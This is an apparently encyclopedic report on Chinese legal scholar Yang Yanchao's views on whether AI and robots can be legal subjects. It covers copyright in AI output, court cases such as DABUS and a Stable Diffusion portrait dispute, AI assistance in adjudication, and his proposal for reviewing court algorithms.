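# Yang Yanchao on the legal status of robots and artificial intelligence

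## Yang Yanchao, his writings and the question of legal status

The question of artificial intelligence's legal status is whether the law should treat a machine that writes, invents or causes harm as a subject, which can hold its own rights and duties, or as an object that belongs to somebody else. Yang Yanchao (杨延超), a research fellow at the Institute of Law of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences in Beijing, is one of the Chinese lawyers who have written on this question. He came to it through copyright law and experiments with legal software. He discusses it directly in one paper, from 2022, and elsewhere mentions it only in passing.

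### Subjects, objects and limited personality

A legal subject is anything the law treats as able to hold rights and duties. The standard case is a human being, who can own a house, sign a lease and take a neighbour to court. A company is also a subject, although it has no body, and no mind apart from the people who run it. It owns its premises and owes its debts, and its creditors ordinarily cannot collect from the shareholders. A car is a legal object, a thing that subjects hold rights over. Its owner can sell it or pledge it against a loan. If it runs someone over, the injured person claims against the driver, the owner or the manufacturer, not the car.

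In February 2016 the US road safety agency told Google that the company's self-driving system could count as the "driver" under federal law. Guo Shaofei (2018), a law scholar at Henan Normal University, uses the episode in *“电子人”法律主体论* ("On the Electronic Person as a Legal Subject") to support making AI a legal subject. It offers only limited support, because the agency was answering a question about vehicle safety standards and did not give the software the capacity to own property or owe debts. But Guo is right that the classification has important consequences. In Guo's analysis, copyright in a machine's output, liability for the harm it does and the validity of contracts it concludes all depend on whether AI is a subject or an object.

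For now, courts mostly avoid the choice by looking for the person responsible. Chen Lei (2026), in *利用人工智能实施刑事犯罪案件时有发生*, a newspaper report on crimes committed with AI, describes a fraud in the city of Huangshi in April 2025. A man visited old people living alone and put through calls from accomplices, who used AI to imitate the voice of the victim's grandson. Three people lost 60,000 yuan in cash. The court sentenced the man to two years and one month in prison for fraud, without having to consider the software's legal status. The case illustrates the tool theory, which holds that AI is only an instrument and that its acts are legally those of the people behind it.

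The theory fits a case in which humans planned every step, but it fits less well when the system itself determines part of the outcome. Chen reports that at a conference in Beijing in June 2026, the criminal lawyer Wang Zhixiang warned that AI puts heavy strain on rules of responsibility that cover only natural and legal persons. The specialists Chen interviewed still saw no need for a major revision of criminal law.

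Assigning credit raises the same difficulty as assigning blame. After a mathematician announced that AI had helped to find a path to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, Guangming Daily's *推进人工智能辅助科研规范有序发展* (2026) discussed who owns the intellectual property in the result. Under the tool theory, the owner is a human or a company, and the only dispute is over which one.

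There are intermediate positions between subject and object. Legal personality, the standing of a legal subject, can be full or limited to certain rights and duties. A company already has less of it than a human being, since it cannot marry or make a will. How far legal personality can be divided depends on one's theory of personhood. *AI as Legal Persons*, by Novelli, Floridi and Sartor, distinguishes "singularist" theories, which treat personhood as one status that a being has or lacks, from "clustered" theories, which treat it as a bundle of separate rights and duties, only some of which a legislature may choose to grant. Someone who holds a clustered theory can therefore propose that an AI system hold a copyright without proposing that it vote, draw a salary or be protected from being switched off. A singularist will find the same proposal either incoherent or far more radical than it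 looks.

Lawyers can also create such standing through a legal fiction, which treats something in law as if it were what it is not. The usual example is the company as a "person". *Beyond Personhood*, a study of how the concept of personhood evolved, traces the device from the *persona ficta* (fictional person) of Roman law to corporations, trusts and parts of the natural environment. It argues that personhood has served practical purposes of governance and has not depended on the holder being a moral agent. If that is correct, nobody needs to establish that a machine thinks or feels before making it a legal subject, but whoever proposes the fiction has to show that it achieves something that ordinary rules on ownership and liability cannot.

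### The Civil Code and the plan of 2017

The second article of China's Civil Code, in force since January 2021, lists the subjects whose relations the Code governs as natural persons, legal persons and unincorporated organisations. A natural person is a human being, from birth to death. A legal person is an organisation, such as a company, that holds rights and bears obligations independently. An unincorporated organisation, such as a partnership, acts in its own name but is not a legal person, and its investors or founders are generally liable for debts its assets do not cover. AI is not on the list. Other articles deal with digital matters, but not as subjects. One refers to the protection of data and virtual property, and another forbids violating people's rights in their likeness by forging it with information technology.

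Two features of the Code complicate any quick argument about machines. First, it separates the capacity to hold rights from the capacity to exercise them. A newborn can own a flat, for example, while a guardian manages it. Since a newborn is a legal subject without being competent, a program's ability or inability to run its own affairs does not by itself settle whether it can be one. Second, the Code deems a fetus to have the capacity for rights where inheritance or gifts are at stake, and cancels that capacity retroactively if the child is stillborn. Chinese civil law thus already includes a limited and conditional form of legal personality, but it grants this for the sake of a future human being, a reason that cannot simply be carried over to software.

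Yang and Fanaei (2023), in *Legal Status of Intelligent Robots in Chinese Law*, compared intelligent robots with the elements of personality in civil law and concluded that robots fit the definition of neither a natural person nor a legal person. They recommended relying on product liability, the rules under which a producer answers for defective goods. This Yang, who signs with the initial L, is probably Yang Lixin (杨立新), another Chinese scholar who works on the same question, and certainly not Yang Yanchao. Their opinions are easy to confuse because they share a surname.

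The matter became urgent for Chinese lawyers in July 2017, when the State Council, China's cabinet, published its Development Plan for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence, which made AI a national strategy. As Guo quotes it, the plan called for clarifying "the legal subject of AI" (人工智能法律主体) and the related rights, duties and responsibilities. The Chinese phrase could mean that lawmakers should settle whether AI is itself a legal subject. It could equally mean that they should settle which person or company is answerable for an AI system, which presupposes that AI remains an object. Guo uses the sentence to propose a new kind of subject, the "electronic person", which the wording allows but does not require.

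Liu Yanhong (2019), in *人工智能法学研究的反智化批判* ("A Critique of Anti-Intellectualism in Legal Research on AI"), observed that publications on AI in criminal law had grown explosively since 2017 and suggested that the policy signal from the plan was perhaps the cause. The article complains of academic bubbles and of "false problems" that scholars had manufactured by joining the words "AI" and "law". Yang's *Robot Law* (机器人法) came out in 2019, at the height of this wave. Much of the debate around it responded to the plan and had few decided cases to work from.

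Legislation has not yet settled the question of legal status. Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026), an interview with two legal scholars, describes the state of legislation in July 2026. The State Council's legislative plan for the year called for faster work on a comprehensive law for the "healthy development" of AI. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the country's legislature, provided for research and drafting, with deliberation to follow if circumstances allowed. One of the scholars, Zhi Zhenfeng, is Yang's colleague at the Institute of Law.

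### Yang's career and the texts that bear on his view

Yang comes from Suihua, in the north-eastern province of Heilongjiang. The author's note to Yang (2024), *大模型时代我国人工智能法学理论体系的构建* ("Construction of China's AI Law Theoretical System in the Era of Foundation Model"), describes him as a research fellow, professor, supervisor of doctoral students and director of the centre for science, technology and law. His professorship is at the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences.

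His earlier field was copyright. In 2007 Law Press published his book on moral rights (作品精神权利论). These rights protect an author's personal tie to a work and include the right to be named on it. They are separate from the right to earn money from the work. He cited the book in 2022 when discussing what it means for a robot to sign a work. This background may explain why he considers AI as a possible legal subject in connection with authorship, while other Chinese writers start from crime or accidents.

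He has also built the kind of system he writes about, or at least directed its training. *司法裁判における人工知能の応用に関する法理分析* ("A Jurisprudential Analysis of the Use of AI in Adjudication"; Yang, 2020) describes a laboratory that had by then spent more than ten years on legal AI. One of its programs, FILE, learned to draft the written opinions that lawyers submit for clients in intellectual property cases. The laboratory then turned to judgments, training a program on large numbers of past decisions.

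The results varied with the type of case. Yang distinguishes "individual" cases, in which background, relationships and motive differ every time, from "common" ones, which repeat a pattern. The drafts were unsatisfactory for homicide, his example of an individual case, and better for traffic violations and intellectual property disputes, which he counts as common. The laboratory organized its model for the reasoning in criminal judgments around the four elements of a crime in Chinese doctrine: the interest harmed, the outward conduct, the offender and the offender's state of mind. The program had to connect the facts of the case to each element. Yang doesn't report the number of test cases, an error rate or a comparison with drafts by human lawyers. The experiments are therefore poor evidence of how well the machines wrote, though they are good evidence of where his ideas about machines come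 from.

They also show that Yang uses "robot" to mean any AI system that learns and decides, including pure software such as FILE, which has no body. This is wider than the official Chinese definition. The national standard that Guo cites requires a mechanism with at least two programmable axes that moves in its environment, and FILE would meet none of these requirements. Readers who picture a humanoid machine whenever Yang writes "robot" will misunderstand most of his proposals.

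Four texts bear on Yang's view of legal status, and their value as evidence varies greatly. The longest is his 2019 book, also from Law Press, whose full title is *Robot Law: Building a New Order for the Future of Humanity*. Its text, its table of contents, and any reviews or interviews about it were unavailable, so this account relies on Yang's own footnotes to it. The 2020 paper cites the book six times: for the value of legal data in machine learning, for the difference between "linear" and "non-linear" logic, for FILE, and, on page 446, for the objection that algorithms are opaque. None of these references concerns legal status. When Yang writes in the same paper that robots have outgrown the tool theory, he cites a 2018 article by Xu Zhongyuan on the "instrumental personality" of intelligent robots. A book of that length and title may well have a chapter on robots as legal subjects,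 but until someone quotes such a chapter, the book cannot support any claim about what Yang thought on this question in 2019.

The 2020 paper appeared in Japanese in Waseda University's journal of comparative law, among the contributions to a Japanese-Chinese symposium. One footnote cites a web page consulted in August 2019, which places the writing close in time to the book. The paper is about the use of AI in courts and addresses legal status only in passing. Its evidence on that question is indirect, consisting of the remark on the tool theory and a division of tasks between judge and machine, from which one can infer something about the standing Yang would allow the machine.

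Only one of the four texts addresses the question directly. In *人工知能と知的財産権の変革* ("Artificial Intelligence and the Transformation of Intellectual Property Rights"), Yang (2022) asks who should hold the rights in a work that AI has made on its own, and finds the idea of treating the AI as a fictional legal subject worth pursuing further. This is the best available evidence of his position, but the paper deals only with intellectual property, so it does not show what he would say about accidents or crimes. It also comes from the Waseda symposium series and contains a translator's note, so the exact Japanese wording is presumably the translator's, and a close reading of his position might depend on that wording.

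The 2024 article, which Yang submitted in October 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT, addresses the broader question of how AI law can become a discipline with its own objects of study, methods and conception of justice. According to the abstract, the transition from weak to strong AI will challenge legal theory, and human values, rights and safety must be secured during it. The abstract does not mention AI as a legal subject, so it is unclear from the abstract whether Yang had dropped the 2022 idea or had only turned to another topic. A short search found nothing by him from 2025 or 2026, so this report cannot give his opinion of the far more capable systems of those years.

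## His argument that AI is more than a tool

Yang (2022) opens his paper on AI and intellectual property with the case of DABUS, an AI program created by Stephen Thaler, a developer in Missouri. In 2018 Thaler began applying for patents on two inventions that he credited to DABUS. They were a drinks container with a fractal outline, which a prosthetic hand or a robot arm can grip easily, and a light that flashes in a distinctive pattern to attract attention. British, European and American authorities rejected the applications, but South Africa granted a patent in July 2021 that names DABUS as the inventor. The grant carries limited weight because South Africa checks only the formalities of an application. According to a footnote in Yang's paper, Thaler himself received the patent right.

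Being credited with an invention and owning it are thus separate matters, and Yang does not always keep them apart.

### From self-learning to ownership

Yang starts from the claim that AI now creates things alongside humans and companies. He argues that AI learns and decides for itself, which a tool in the tool theory's sense does not do. A typewriter prints the letters its typist strikes, whereas a language model can produce a poem its programmers never foresaw. Yang concludes that the law cannot simply credit such results to the AI's developer. He does not define self-learning or self-decision, or say how much of either a program needs to be more than a tool. The omission matters because a spam filter also learns from data and sorts messages on its own.

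He then separates works that AI makes alone from works that humans and AI make together. He considers three possible owners for the first group: the developer, the owners of the training material, and the AI itself as a fictional legal subject.

Yang accepts that the developer has rights in the program, but he distinguishes the program from its output. The developer knows the algorithm in detail, but the output also depends on data and on the learning process, which the developer can't fully control. He also argues that giving developers the moral rights as well would make a good programmer look like a good writer.

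Yang objects that giving the output to the owners of the training material ignores the algorithm's influence. There may also be too many owners to list, which would leave the ownership of the output unknown. This second objection is convincing where the owners are millions of individual authors, but less so where one company has assembled the data. Li Yu (2023), in *中国におけるAI 生成物の著作物性及び権利帰属に関する一考察* ("A Study of Copyrightability and Ownership of AI Output in China"), proposes such a data holder as the owner, either alone or jointly with others involved in the project.

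Yang thinks only one of the three ideas, the fictional subject, is worth pursuing. His model is the company, a fiction that he thinks mainly solves the problem of dividing up benefits. He expects the same from giving an AI its own rights. Legal rules would govern the management and licensing of its works, as well as the relations between the developer, the investors and the agent who acts for the AI. Since the AI would hold the rights in its own output, the law could also distinguish its legal personality from the developer's and credit works correctly.

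This list does not include users, whom Yang discusses only under collaboration. His first example there is the smartphone camera, which focuses, colours and retouches by itself. In the same discussion he proposes a method of "algorithm subtraction" (アルゴリズム控除法), which deducts the algorithm's contribution from the finished invention and counts the remainder as the human's. The larger the remainder, the more likely the law is to protect the result. Yang gives no unit of measurement and no worked example.

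The method also fits badly with the fiction. If a designer contributes a tenth of an invention, subtraction leaves little to protect, but if the designer contributes nothing, the invention counts as the AI's independent work and the AI may own all of it. A smaller human contribution could bring stronger protection, and Yang does not address this.

### What Yang means by a subject

The word "subject" (主体) changes meaning during the paper. In the abstract, a subject of creation is whoever actually makes something. In the discussion of the three theories, a subject is the holder of intellectual property. Later, Yang treats an AI that signs a work as its author. In the conclusion, he goes well beyond the abstract's meaning and imagines a robot that applies for intellectual property while its agent exercises the economic rights on its behalf.

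Yang proposes a limited legal personality, created by a legal fiction and covering only intellectual property. This is much less than full legal personality, and he does not discuss whether the AI could be a defendant, pay damages or own anything else. He is cautious even about this limited proposal and restricts his predictions to weak AI, so the proposal does not depend on machines being conscious. He expects that a future strong AI, with human-like reasoning and feelings, might force lawyers to rewrite the concepts altogether.

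It is unclear how long he has held this view, since the notes to the 2022 paper do not refer to *Robot Law*. After OpenAI presented its video model Sora, Yang (2024) returned to authorship and ownership in *Sora影视创作模式引发的版权变革与应对* ("Copyright Changes Arising from the Sora Model of Film-Making and Responses to Them"). The abstract describes both as under challenge and refers to a new form of human-machine cooperation, but it does not mention the AI as an owner.

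### Towards a purely economic right

Yang calls copyright a "dual" right because it combines economic and moral rights, and he thinks AI is turning it into a single, economic right. AI draws on so much data from so many people that nobody can identify any one person's personality in the result.

He then reinterprets the moral rights as powers over property. A signature shows where a work comes from, which makes it similar to possession of a physical thing. The rights to publish a work, alter it and keep others from distorting it fix its form, much as an owner decides what happens to a chair. This interpretation doesn't require the AI to have feelings about its work.

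Yang's argument is weak where he applies the presumption that whoever signs a work is its author to an AI that signs. China's Copyright Law extends this presumption only to the three kinds of subject listed in the Civil Code, so an AI would already have to be a legal subject to benefit from it. One of the cases Yang cites supports this objection. Dreamwriter, a program of the internet company Tencent, produced a stock-market report with a note that the robot had written it automatically. The court protected the report but treated it as Tencent's. Li describes this as the first Chinese ruling to recognise an AI-written article as a work.

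If Yang is right about the trend, machine personality becomes easier to grant, because nobody has to find a personality in the machine for moral rights to protect. It also becomes harder to justify, because a purely economic right can belong to anyone, and a company can already collect the money and enforce the right. The trend also undermines one of his reasons for rejecting ownership by developers, which is that a name on a work affects how the public judges the person named. If a signature merely indicates origin, a label naming the model would be enough, without giving the model any rights.

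Official opinion in China has been more traditional. In comments to the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency, China's Ministry of Science and Technology described literary and artistic works as embodying the author's personality. It asked WIPO to consider whether works made by AI should carry moral rights.

### One image under three rules

A real dispute shows what the choice of owner changes. In February 2023, a user surnamed Li made a close-up portrait of a young woman at dusk with Stable Diffusion, an image-generating model. Li selected the model, wrote prompts for what the picture should and should not contain, set the parameters and posted the result on the social platform Xiaohongshu. A few days later, someone surnamed Liu cropped out Li's watermark and used the picture to illustrate an online article. Li sued for an apology and damages. The case is the first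 in the Beijing Internet Court's *涉人工智能典型案例* (2025) ("Model Cases Involving AI").

| | The user owns the image | The developer owns it | The machine is author and owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can sue Liu? | Li | The company behind the model | The machine, through an agent |
| May Li sell prints? | Yes | Only with the company's permission | Only with the agent's permission |
| Whose name belongs on it? | Li's | The company's | The model's |
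| How long do the economic rights last? | Li's lifetime plus 50 years | 50 years from publication | No existing rule fits |

Ownership by the user is the simplest rule, since Li is easy to find and has a reason to sue. But it can give someone decades of exclusive rights for a few minutes' work. Under the developer rule, one company would accumulate rights in everything its customers make. It could transfer those rights to its customers by contract, and probably would if it wanted to keep attracting them, so the rule matters most when the terms of use don't cover ownership.

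Yang's machine rule leaves open who appoints the agent and which machine is the author. If the developer appoints the agent, the money may still go to the developer, as it would under the developer rule, but with an extra office involved. Many people run their own copies of Stable Diffusion, so the author could be the model, Li's copy of it or one particular version. A company is identified by its entry in a register, and an AI that owned rights would need something similar. A legislature could avoid most of these difficulties by naming the machine as author and giving the rights to a human, roughly as South Africa did with DABUS, but the machine would then own nothing.

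*Research on the Ownership Determination of Copyright of Artificial Intelligence Generated Works* compares five options, adding the investor and the public domain to the three in the table. If the picture were in the public domain, Liu could use it without paying anyone, and Li would have no copyright claim.

### Does independence make a machine a legal person?

If Yang is right that developers don't control what their systems produce, the developer is probably not the author, but this doesn't show that the machine is, let alone that it can own property. Yang reaches that idea by ruling out two other candidates, which works only if his list of candidates is complete. It leaves out the user, the investor and the possibility that nobody owns the work. He could reply that AI working independently has, by definition, no user who contributed anything creative, but that would rule out only the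 user.

Other Chinese writers start from much the same premise as Yang but reach different conclusions. Yu Wenwen (2022), in *再论人工智能生成内容在著作权法上的权益归属* ("Ownership of AI-Generated Content in Copyright Law Revisited"), accepts that the law can't allocate ownership by looking for a human will once human control fades. Yu concludes that such output should enter the public domain, because copyright exists to encourage human creators. *驳人工智能"创作工具说"* (2024) ("Against the 'Creative Tool' Theory of AI") is even closer to Yang. It argues that AI is not a tool under copyright law, because neither designers nor users can predict its output, and that the AI's contribution must be excluded from protection even where a human has edited the result. On this view, most AI output is unprotected.

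In *论智能机器人创作物的著作权保护* ("On Copyright Protection for the Creations of Intelligent Robots"), Shi Guanbin (2018) sees no necessary link between protecting a robot's works and giving the robot legal personality. The law can treat the works as indirect creations of the robot's owner.

A defender of the tool theory would also dispute the premise, because tools can be unpredictable. A photographer who leaves a motion-triggered camera in a forest can't predict which animal will set it off, but still chooses the place, the lens and the angle. *机器中的作者与创作* (2024) ("Author and Creation in the Machine") follows the problem from photography to generative AI and defines the author as the person who conceives a work and controls its execution. Depending on the case, that is the designer, the user or nobody. The phone maker Xiaomi applied the tool theory to inventions in its comments to WIPO, *WIPO 意见反馈问题整理*.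 It argued that an AI program may make the decision in operation, but that the decision results from the guidance people gave during training. Xiaomi has an interest in this answer, which keeps inventions with the people and companies that control the machines. The argument is also too broad, since teachers guide their students' training without becoming authors of the students' books.

The tool theory is nonetheless the prevailing view. Cong Lixian and Li Yonglin (2023) describe it that way in *生成式 AI的作品认定与版权归属* ("Generative AI: Recognition of Works and Copyright Ownership") and add that courts have adopted it. Ding Wenjie (2023), in *通用人工智能视野下著作权法的逻辑回归* ("The Return to the Logic of Copyright Law"), also describes it as the prevailing view but wants to replace it. In Japan, Kanno (2026) concludes in *AI 生成物の知的財産権における権利主体に関する一考察* ("A Study of the Rights Holder in AI Output") that generative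 AI at its present level is still a tool and that the rights belong to the person using it.

Yang's best answer would be to argue from usefulness instead of independence. Legislatures made companies legal subjects because that was convenient. The tool theory also gives odd results when the human does almost nothing. If someone types "write me a novel", either that person counts as its author or nobody owns the novel, and then whoever paid for the system gets nothing from the copyright. Treating the AI as a fictional legal subject could direct money to the investors while keeping the public record accurate about who wrote the book.

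This position is reasonable, but self-learning then justifies only naming the machine in the record. The case for ownership by the machine rests on convenience alone, and a statute could more simply give the rights to the investor and require a label. Yang does not compare the two arrangements. He would also have to show that anybody needs the extra reward. Ding would ask whether the human or the AI contributed most of the original expression. Where it was the AI, and existing incentives already sustain the output, Ding sees no need to give new rights to the system's owners, designers or users.

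China's Ministry of Science and Technology raised a different difficulty with letting AI systems own patents. It told WIPO that anyone who wants this should first establish that the system can bear responsibility, since rights and obligations go together. A company bears responsibility with its own assets. Yang could propose that an AI's royalties serve the same purpose, but he doesn't.

### Chinese courts and the patent office

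When Yang wrote, Chinese judges disagreed about whether copyright could protect works made by AI. He contrasts the Dreamwriter ruling with a Beijing appeal between the Feilin law firm and the search company Baidu. He reports that the court in that appeal refused copyright for a work made by AI. Since then, courts have tended to protect AI output, but as the property of the human or company that used the system.

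Li's portrait is the leading example. The Beijing Internet Court found that Li had made an intellectual contribution from the first idea to the final selection, and that Li's adjustments expressed personal taste. It therefore held that the picture was a work of art under copyright law. The AI could not be its author because the statute limits authorship to existing legal subjects.

At the hearing the court confirmed that changing individual prompts or parameters produced a different picture. This shows that the user's choices affected the result, but a user who can't foresee how the picture will change is not fully in control of it. Wan Yong and Li Yalan (2026) make the second point in *论人工智能时代著作权法的功能实现* ("On Realising the Functions of Copyright Law in the Age of AI"). They argue that the machine's part matters only because it weakens the causal link between the human's actions and the output,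 and that long, elaborate prompts do not necessarily restore that link.

Cao Bo (2026), in *AIGC著作权保护与知识生产的体系冲突及协调路径* ("Copyright Protection for AI Output and Its Conflict with Knowledge Production"), treats the portrait case as a landmark and notes that a later image case followed its reasoning. Cao thinks the courts' approach is wrong because exclusive rights in AI output distort the incentives to create and reduce the material that everyone may use. Cao would protect only compilations made by selecting and arranging AI output, and would let others use them under a statutory licence.

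Courts have also limited protection. National Law Review's *Shanghai Huangpu District People's Court* (2026) reports a case about six sets of prompts that asked the image generator Midjourney for jellyfish, butterflies and other natural subjects in the style of the Art Nouveau painter Alphonse Mucha. The court held that copyright did not protect the prompts, so a user may own a picture without owning the prompts that produced it.

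By September 2026 the disputes involved whole films. Jingshi Zhibo's *湖北首例AI短剧著作权侵权案宣判* (2026), a news report from Hubei, describes a 47-episode micro-drama, about an hour long in total, that a company made with AI assistance. One day after its release, another firm copied the entire series, changed the title and inserted advertisements. A district court in Wuhan ruled for the company that made it, and the AI figured in the case only as an aid to production.

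The Supreme People's Court issued its first guidelines on AI disputes on 7 September 2026. The 24 articles cover civil, criminal and intellectual property cases, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Top Court Issues First AI Judicial Guidelines* (2026). Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026) describes rules on infringing output that are addressed to users and service providers, as one would expect if AI remains a legal object.

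The rule for inventions is at least as strict. The Chinese patent office's trial guidelines of December 2024 on AI-related applications require every inventor to be a natural person and exclude AI systems. Sasaki (2026), in *AI 相关的发明专利制度问题解析* ("Analysis of Patent Issues in AI-Related Inventions"), reports that Japan's Intellectual Property High Court ruled similarly in the DABUS case. The court held that Japanese law grants patents only for inventions by natural persons and left any change to the legislature. An applicant whose AI did all the inventing must therefore either go without a patent or name a human who invented nothing.

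## What he reserves for humans, and who answers for algorithms

Yang is more cautious about giving machines authority over people than about letting them own copyrights. Yang (2020) wants robots to choose the applicable law and draft judgments, but he reserves the power to judge for humans.

His practical concern is a shortage of judges. In May 2015 China made its courts register every case that met the legal requirements, and registrations that month rose 29% from a year earlier, to 1.13 million. A separate reform capped the number of judges, which fell from more than 210,000 to about 120,000 by 2017. Yang thinks AI can relieve the backlog, and he counts speed as part of justice because a long wait for a ruling harms the people concerned. He imagines robots that check filings and answer litigants' questions, and hearings that people attend remotely. The pressure on the courts has not eased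 since, with a caseload of 37.5 million in 2025, according to the Supreme People's Court's work report of March 2026.

### Why only humans may judge humans

Critics of the "robot judge" ask what right a machine has to judge people, and Yang takes the objection seriously. In his account, judicial power exists because human society needs to govern itself to protect its order, safety and rights, and it presupposes that humans are in charge of that society. He concludes that people can accept only humans as holders of this power. He cites no survey of what people accept, so the argument is best read as one about legitimacy, in which a machine would be the wrong kind of judge even if it ruled correctly.

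Yet Yang also writes that robots have gone far beyond the role the tool theory gives them. The two statements are compatible because the second concerns how a robot's decisions influence judges. If the robot's recommendation matches the judge's experience, the judge grows more confident and rules faster. If they conflict, the judge usually thinks again and rules more cautiously, but may still overrule the robot because, in Yang's view, humans have experience and feeling that it lacks. A judge with little experience of the type of case is fairly likely to adopt the recommendation.

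This is plausible, though Yang offers no observations of judges at work to support it. Agreement between judge and machine may be less reassuring than he suggests, because a machine trained on past judgments can share the judge's mistakes and make the judge more confident in them. Inexperienced judges are the hardest case for his view that judging should be reserved for humans, because they sign decisions the machine has effectively made. That influence does not make the machine a legal person, however, since a standard legal commentary also influences judges and has no rights or duties.

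### A boundary that moves with the technology

Yang calls his division of labour between humans and machines a "golden section". He leaves emotional questions to humans because courts also persuade, educate and mediate, and a judge who mediates has to appeal to people's feelings. Legal questions go to machines, but within that work humans mainly establish the facts and machines mainly apply the law.

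Yang separates facts from law for a technical reason. Robots are good at what he calls "linear" questions, such as whether a signature is genuine, which they can answer by studying the person's earlier signatures. They are bad at "non-linear" ones. For example, if the signature is genuine but the signer claims to have acted under threat and produces a recording, someone has to work out what the recording proves, given the background and its connection with the contract. Yang is using the terms to distinguish narrow questions from those that depend on context. He is not using them in their mathematical sense, in which neural networks are themselves non-linear.

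He considers the application of law closer to the linear kind. Once the facts are fixed, the robot finds the relevant rules and follows a pattern of reasoning learned from earlier judgments. He says this fails for new types of case, which have no earlier judgments to learn from, and after a change in the law, when the learned pattern reflects rules that no longer apply.

Those limits applied to the systems of 2020. A current language model can read the contract, a transcript of the recording and the parties' messages together. It can also work from the text of a new statute before any court has applied it. In May 2026, a Shenzhen court and three research institutions issued the *司法领域智能体技术应用指南* ("Guide to the Application of Agent Technology in the Judicial Field"). The guide describes AI agents that plan their own tasks, reason in steps and use other software.

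Yang expected something like this. He wrote that as algorithms improved, questions would move from the non-linear to the linear category, and robots would then handle more of both the facts and the law. By his own reasoning, much of the fact-finding he assigned to humans in 2020 could now go to machines. This does not affect his argument from self-government, which does not depend on humans being better at the work. But he does not say outright that the human monopoly is permanent, and he ends the paper by suggesting that AI may lead lawyers to redefine trial and judgment.

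He also limits the division between emotion and law to the age of weak AI, when no formula can calculate human feelings precisely. In the abstract of Yang (2024), he describes the move to strong AI as also an opportunity for legal theory, and calls for a theory that can itself evolve. He says lawyers should prevent malicious uses of the technology and steer it towards good. He gives priority to human values, rights and safety, which would fit either a law that keeps AI as an object or a limited legal personality for human benefit, like the one he had considered for copyright two years earlier.

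Chinese courts have since reserved the ruling itself for human judges. Under the Supreme People's Court's December 2022 Opinions on AI in the courts, AI may not replace the judge, however advanced the technology becomes. AI results serve only as a reference, and whoever decides the case remains responsible for it. In March 2026 the court's president, Zhang Jun, told the National People's Congress that AI must keep its "assistive" role and that only judges can be the subjects of judicial responsibility. Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026) called this a red line. Zhang's word for "subject" (主体) is also the one used in "legal subject", but he was assigning responsibility within the courts, not defining who counts as a person.

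Below that line, the 2022 Opinions let machines do a great deal, including help review evidence, a task Yang had left mainly to humans. They also promote software that warns when a ruling deviates from the usual pattern. Yang pictures a judge who disagrees with the machine and quietly thinks again, but these warnings could change that picture because the Opinions list them among the tools of court management. Luo (2026), in *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity*, regards the official story of efficiency and modernization as a façade. The Shenzhen guide itself warns that agents could hollow out the core powers of judges. Training could help judges resist this, but the University of Oxford's *China*, an overview of AI tools in Chinese justice, describes it as neither mandatory nor systematic.

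Companies also gain influence in this way. Zheng Xi (2025), a law professor at Beijing Foreign Studies University, argues in *科技企业参与人工智能司法应用及其规制* ("Technology Companies' Participation in Judicial AI and Its Regulation") that the firms behind court software in effect take part in judging. Zheng would allow them only "limited participation" under supervision. If Zheng is right, a rule that assigns judicial responsibility to the judge alone leaves out some of the people who shape the result.

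### How algorithm review would work

A litigant can ask a biased judge to step down and can argue against the other side's evidence. Yang points out that neither is possible against an algorithm that the litigant cannot understand. Manufacturers often treat their algorithms as trade secrets, and most people could not follow the mathematics or the code even if they saw it. Critics call this the "algorithm black hole". Yang proposes algorithm review, a procedure for disclosing, challenging and correcting the algorithms that courts use.

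Full disclosure would cover the formulas, the code and the ideas behind the design. Anyone could access it online without obstacles from the time a court first uses the system, rather than only after someone complains. It is meant to serve the technical expert a litigant hires. This partly answers the objection that most people cannot read code, but only for litigants who can pay for an expert.

A specialist body, which China did not have when Yang wrote, would hear challenges. Members of the public could bring them as well as people with a stake in a case, under different conditions and time limits. The body would apply three tests:

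- *Truth*: the data the algorithm extracts and the results it computes must contain nothing false.
- *Equality*: neither the algorithm nor its results may discriminate by characteristics such as age, sex, ethnicity, education or household registration.
- *Legality*: both must comply with existing law, above all its mandatory rules.

An algorithm that failed any of these tests would be unlawful, and the challenger could demand that the court stop using it or that it be corrected. A litigant could also ask the review body to find that the defect had caused an earlier judgment. Yang writes that such a finding would have an important influence on a request to annul the judgment, but he does not say that it would annul the judgment.

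Suppose a courier with rural household registration partly loses the use of a hand in a road accident in 2026. Until 2022, Chinese courts based disability compensation on a lower income figure for rural residents than for urban ones. Since then, the urban figure has applied to everyone. Suppose the urban figure is 50,000 yuan a year and the old rural one would be 20,000. The formula multiplies yearly income by 20 years and by the degree of disability, here 10%, so the courier should receive 100,000 yuan. The court's software was trained mostly on judgments from before 2022 and recommends 40,000. The judge, who is new to injury cases, copies the figure.

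The courier's expert may find nothing wrong in the code, because the bias comes from the old judgments. Yang's list of what to disclose is open-ended but does not name training data, an important omission for a system that learns. A better method is for the expert to run the case twice, changing only the registration. When the result jumps from 40,000 to 100,000 yuan, the system has failed the tests of equality and legality. It may still pass the test of truth, since the old judgments were genuine.

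The review body can then have the system stopped or corrected, but to recover the missing 60,000 yuan, the courier must also prove that the defect affected the judgment. This is easy if the judge copied the recommended number, but much harder if the judge says that the recommendation only confirmed a figure reached independently. Yang's account of how advice affects judges is therefore directly relevant to the remedy, although he does not make the connection. He also does not discuss how many final judgments courts should reopen after such a finding, though in this example every rural claimant whose compensation the software had calculated would have a reason to ask for a new judgment.

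Current Chinese rules adopt some of the same standards but don't give the courier this procedure. The 2022 Opinions require systems to be free of discrimination and open to explanation, testing and verification. But they assign the examination to "relevant" responsible bodies and provide for ethics committees. They do not address publishing the code or contesting earlier judgments. Users may decline AI assistance, but no article gives a litigant the right to make the judge work without it. The courier could still appeal on the ordinary ground that the judge had applied the wrong rule.

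### Liability without a machine defendant

In the courier's case, the robot is not a party and pays nothing. If the courier wins, whoever owed compensation for the accident must pay more, and the court has to repair or abandon its software. This is how the law treats a defective machine. Yang also expects traditional product liability to become "algorithm liability" in many cases, as products and algorithms merge. He does not say who would bear it, but product liability falls on producers and sellers, so people and companies would presumably answer for the algorithm.

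The 2020 scheme therefore works without legal personality for machines, but this does not imply that Yang rejects such personality. He does not need to settle the question here, because his remedies target the algorithm and the judgments it influenced. Legal personality would not rule out such remedies, since companies are legal subjects and authorities can still order them to withdraw a product or change a practice. A robot could likewise hold a copyright and still be subject to suspension and repair in court.

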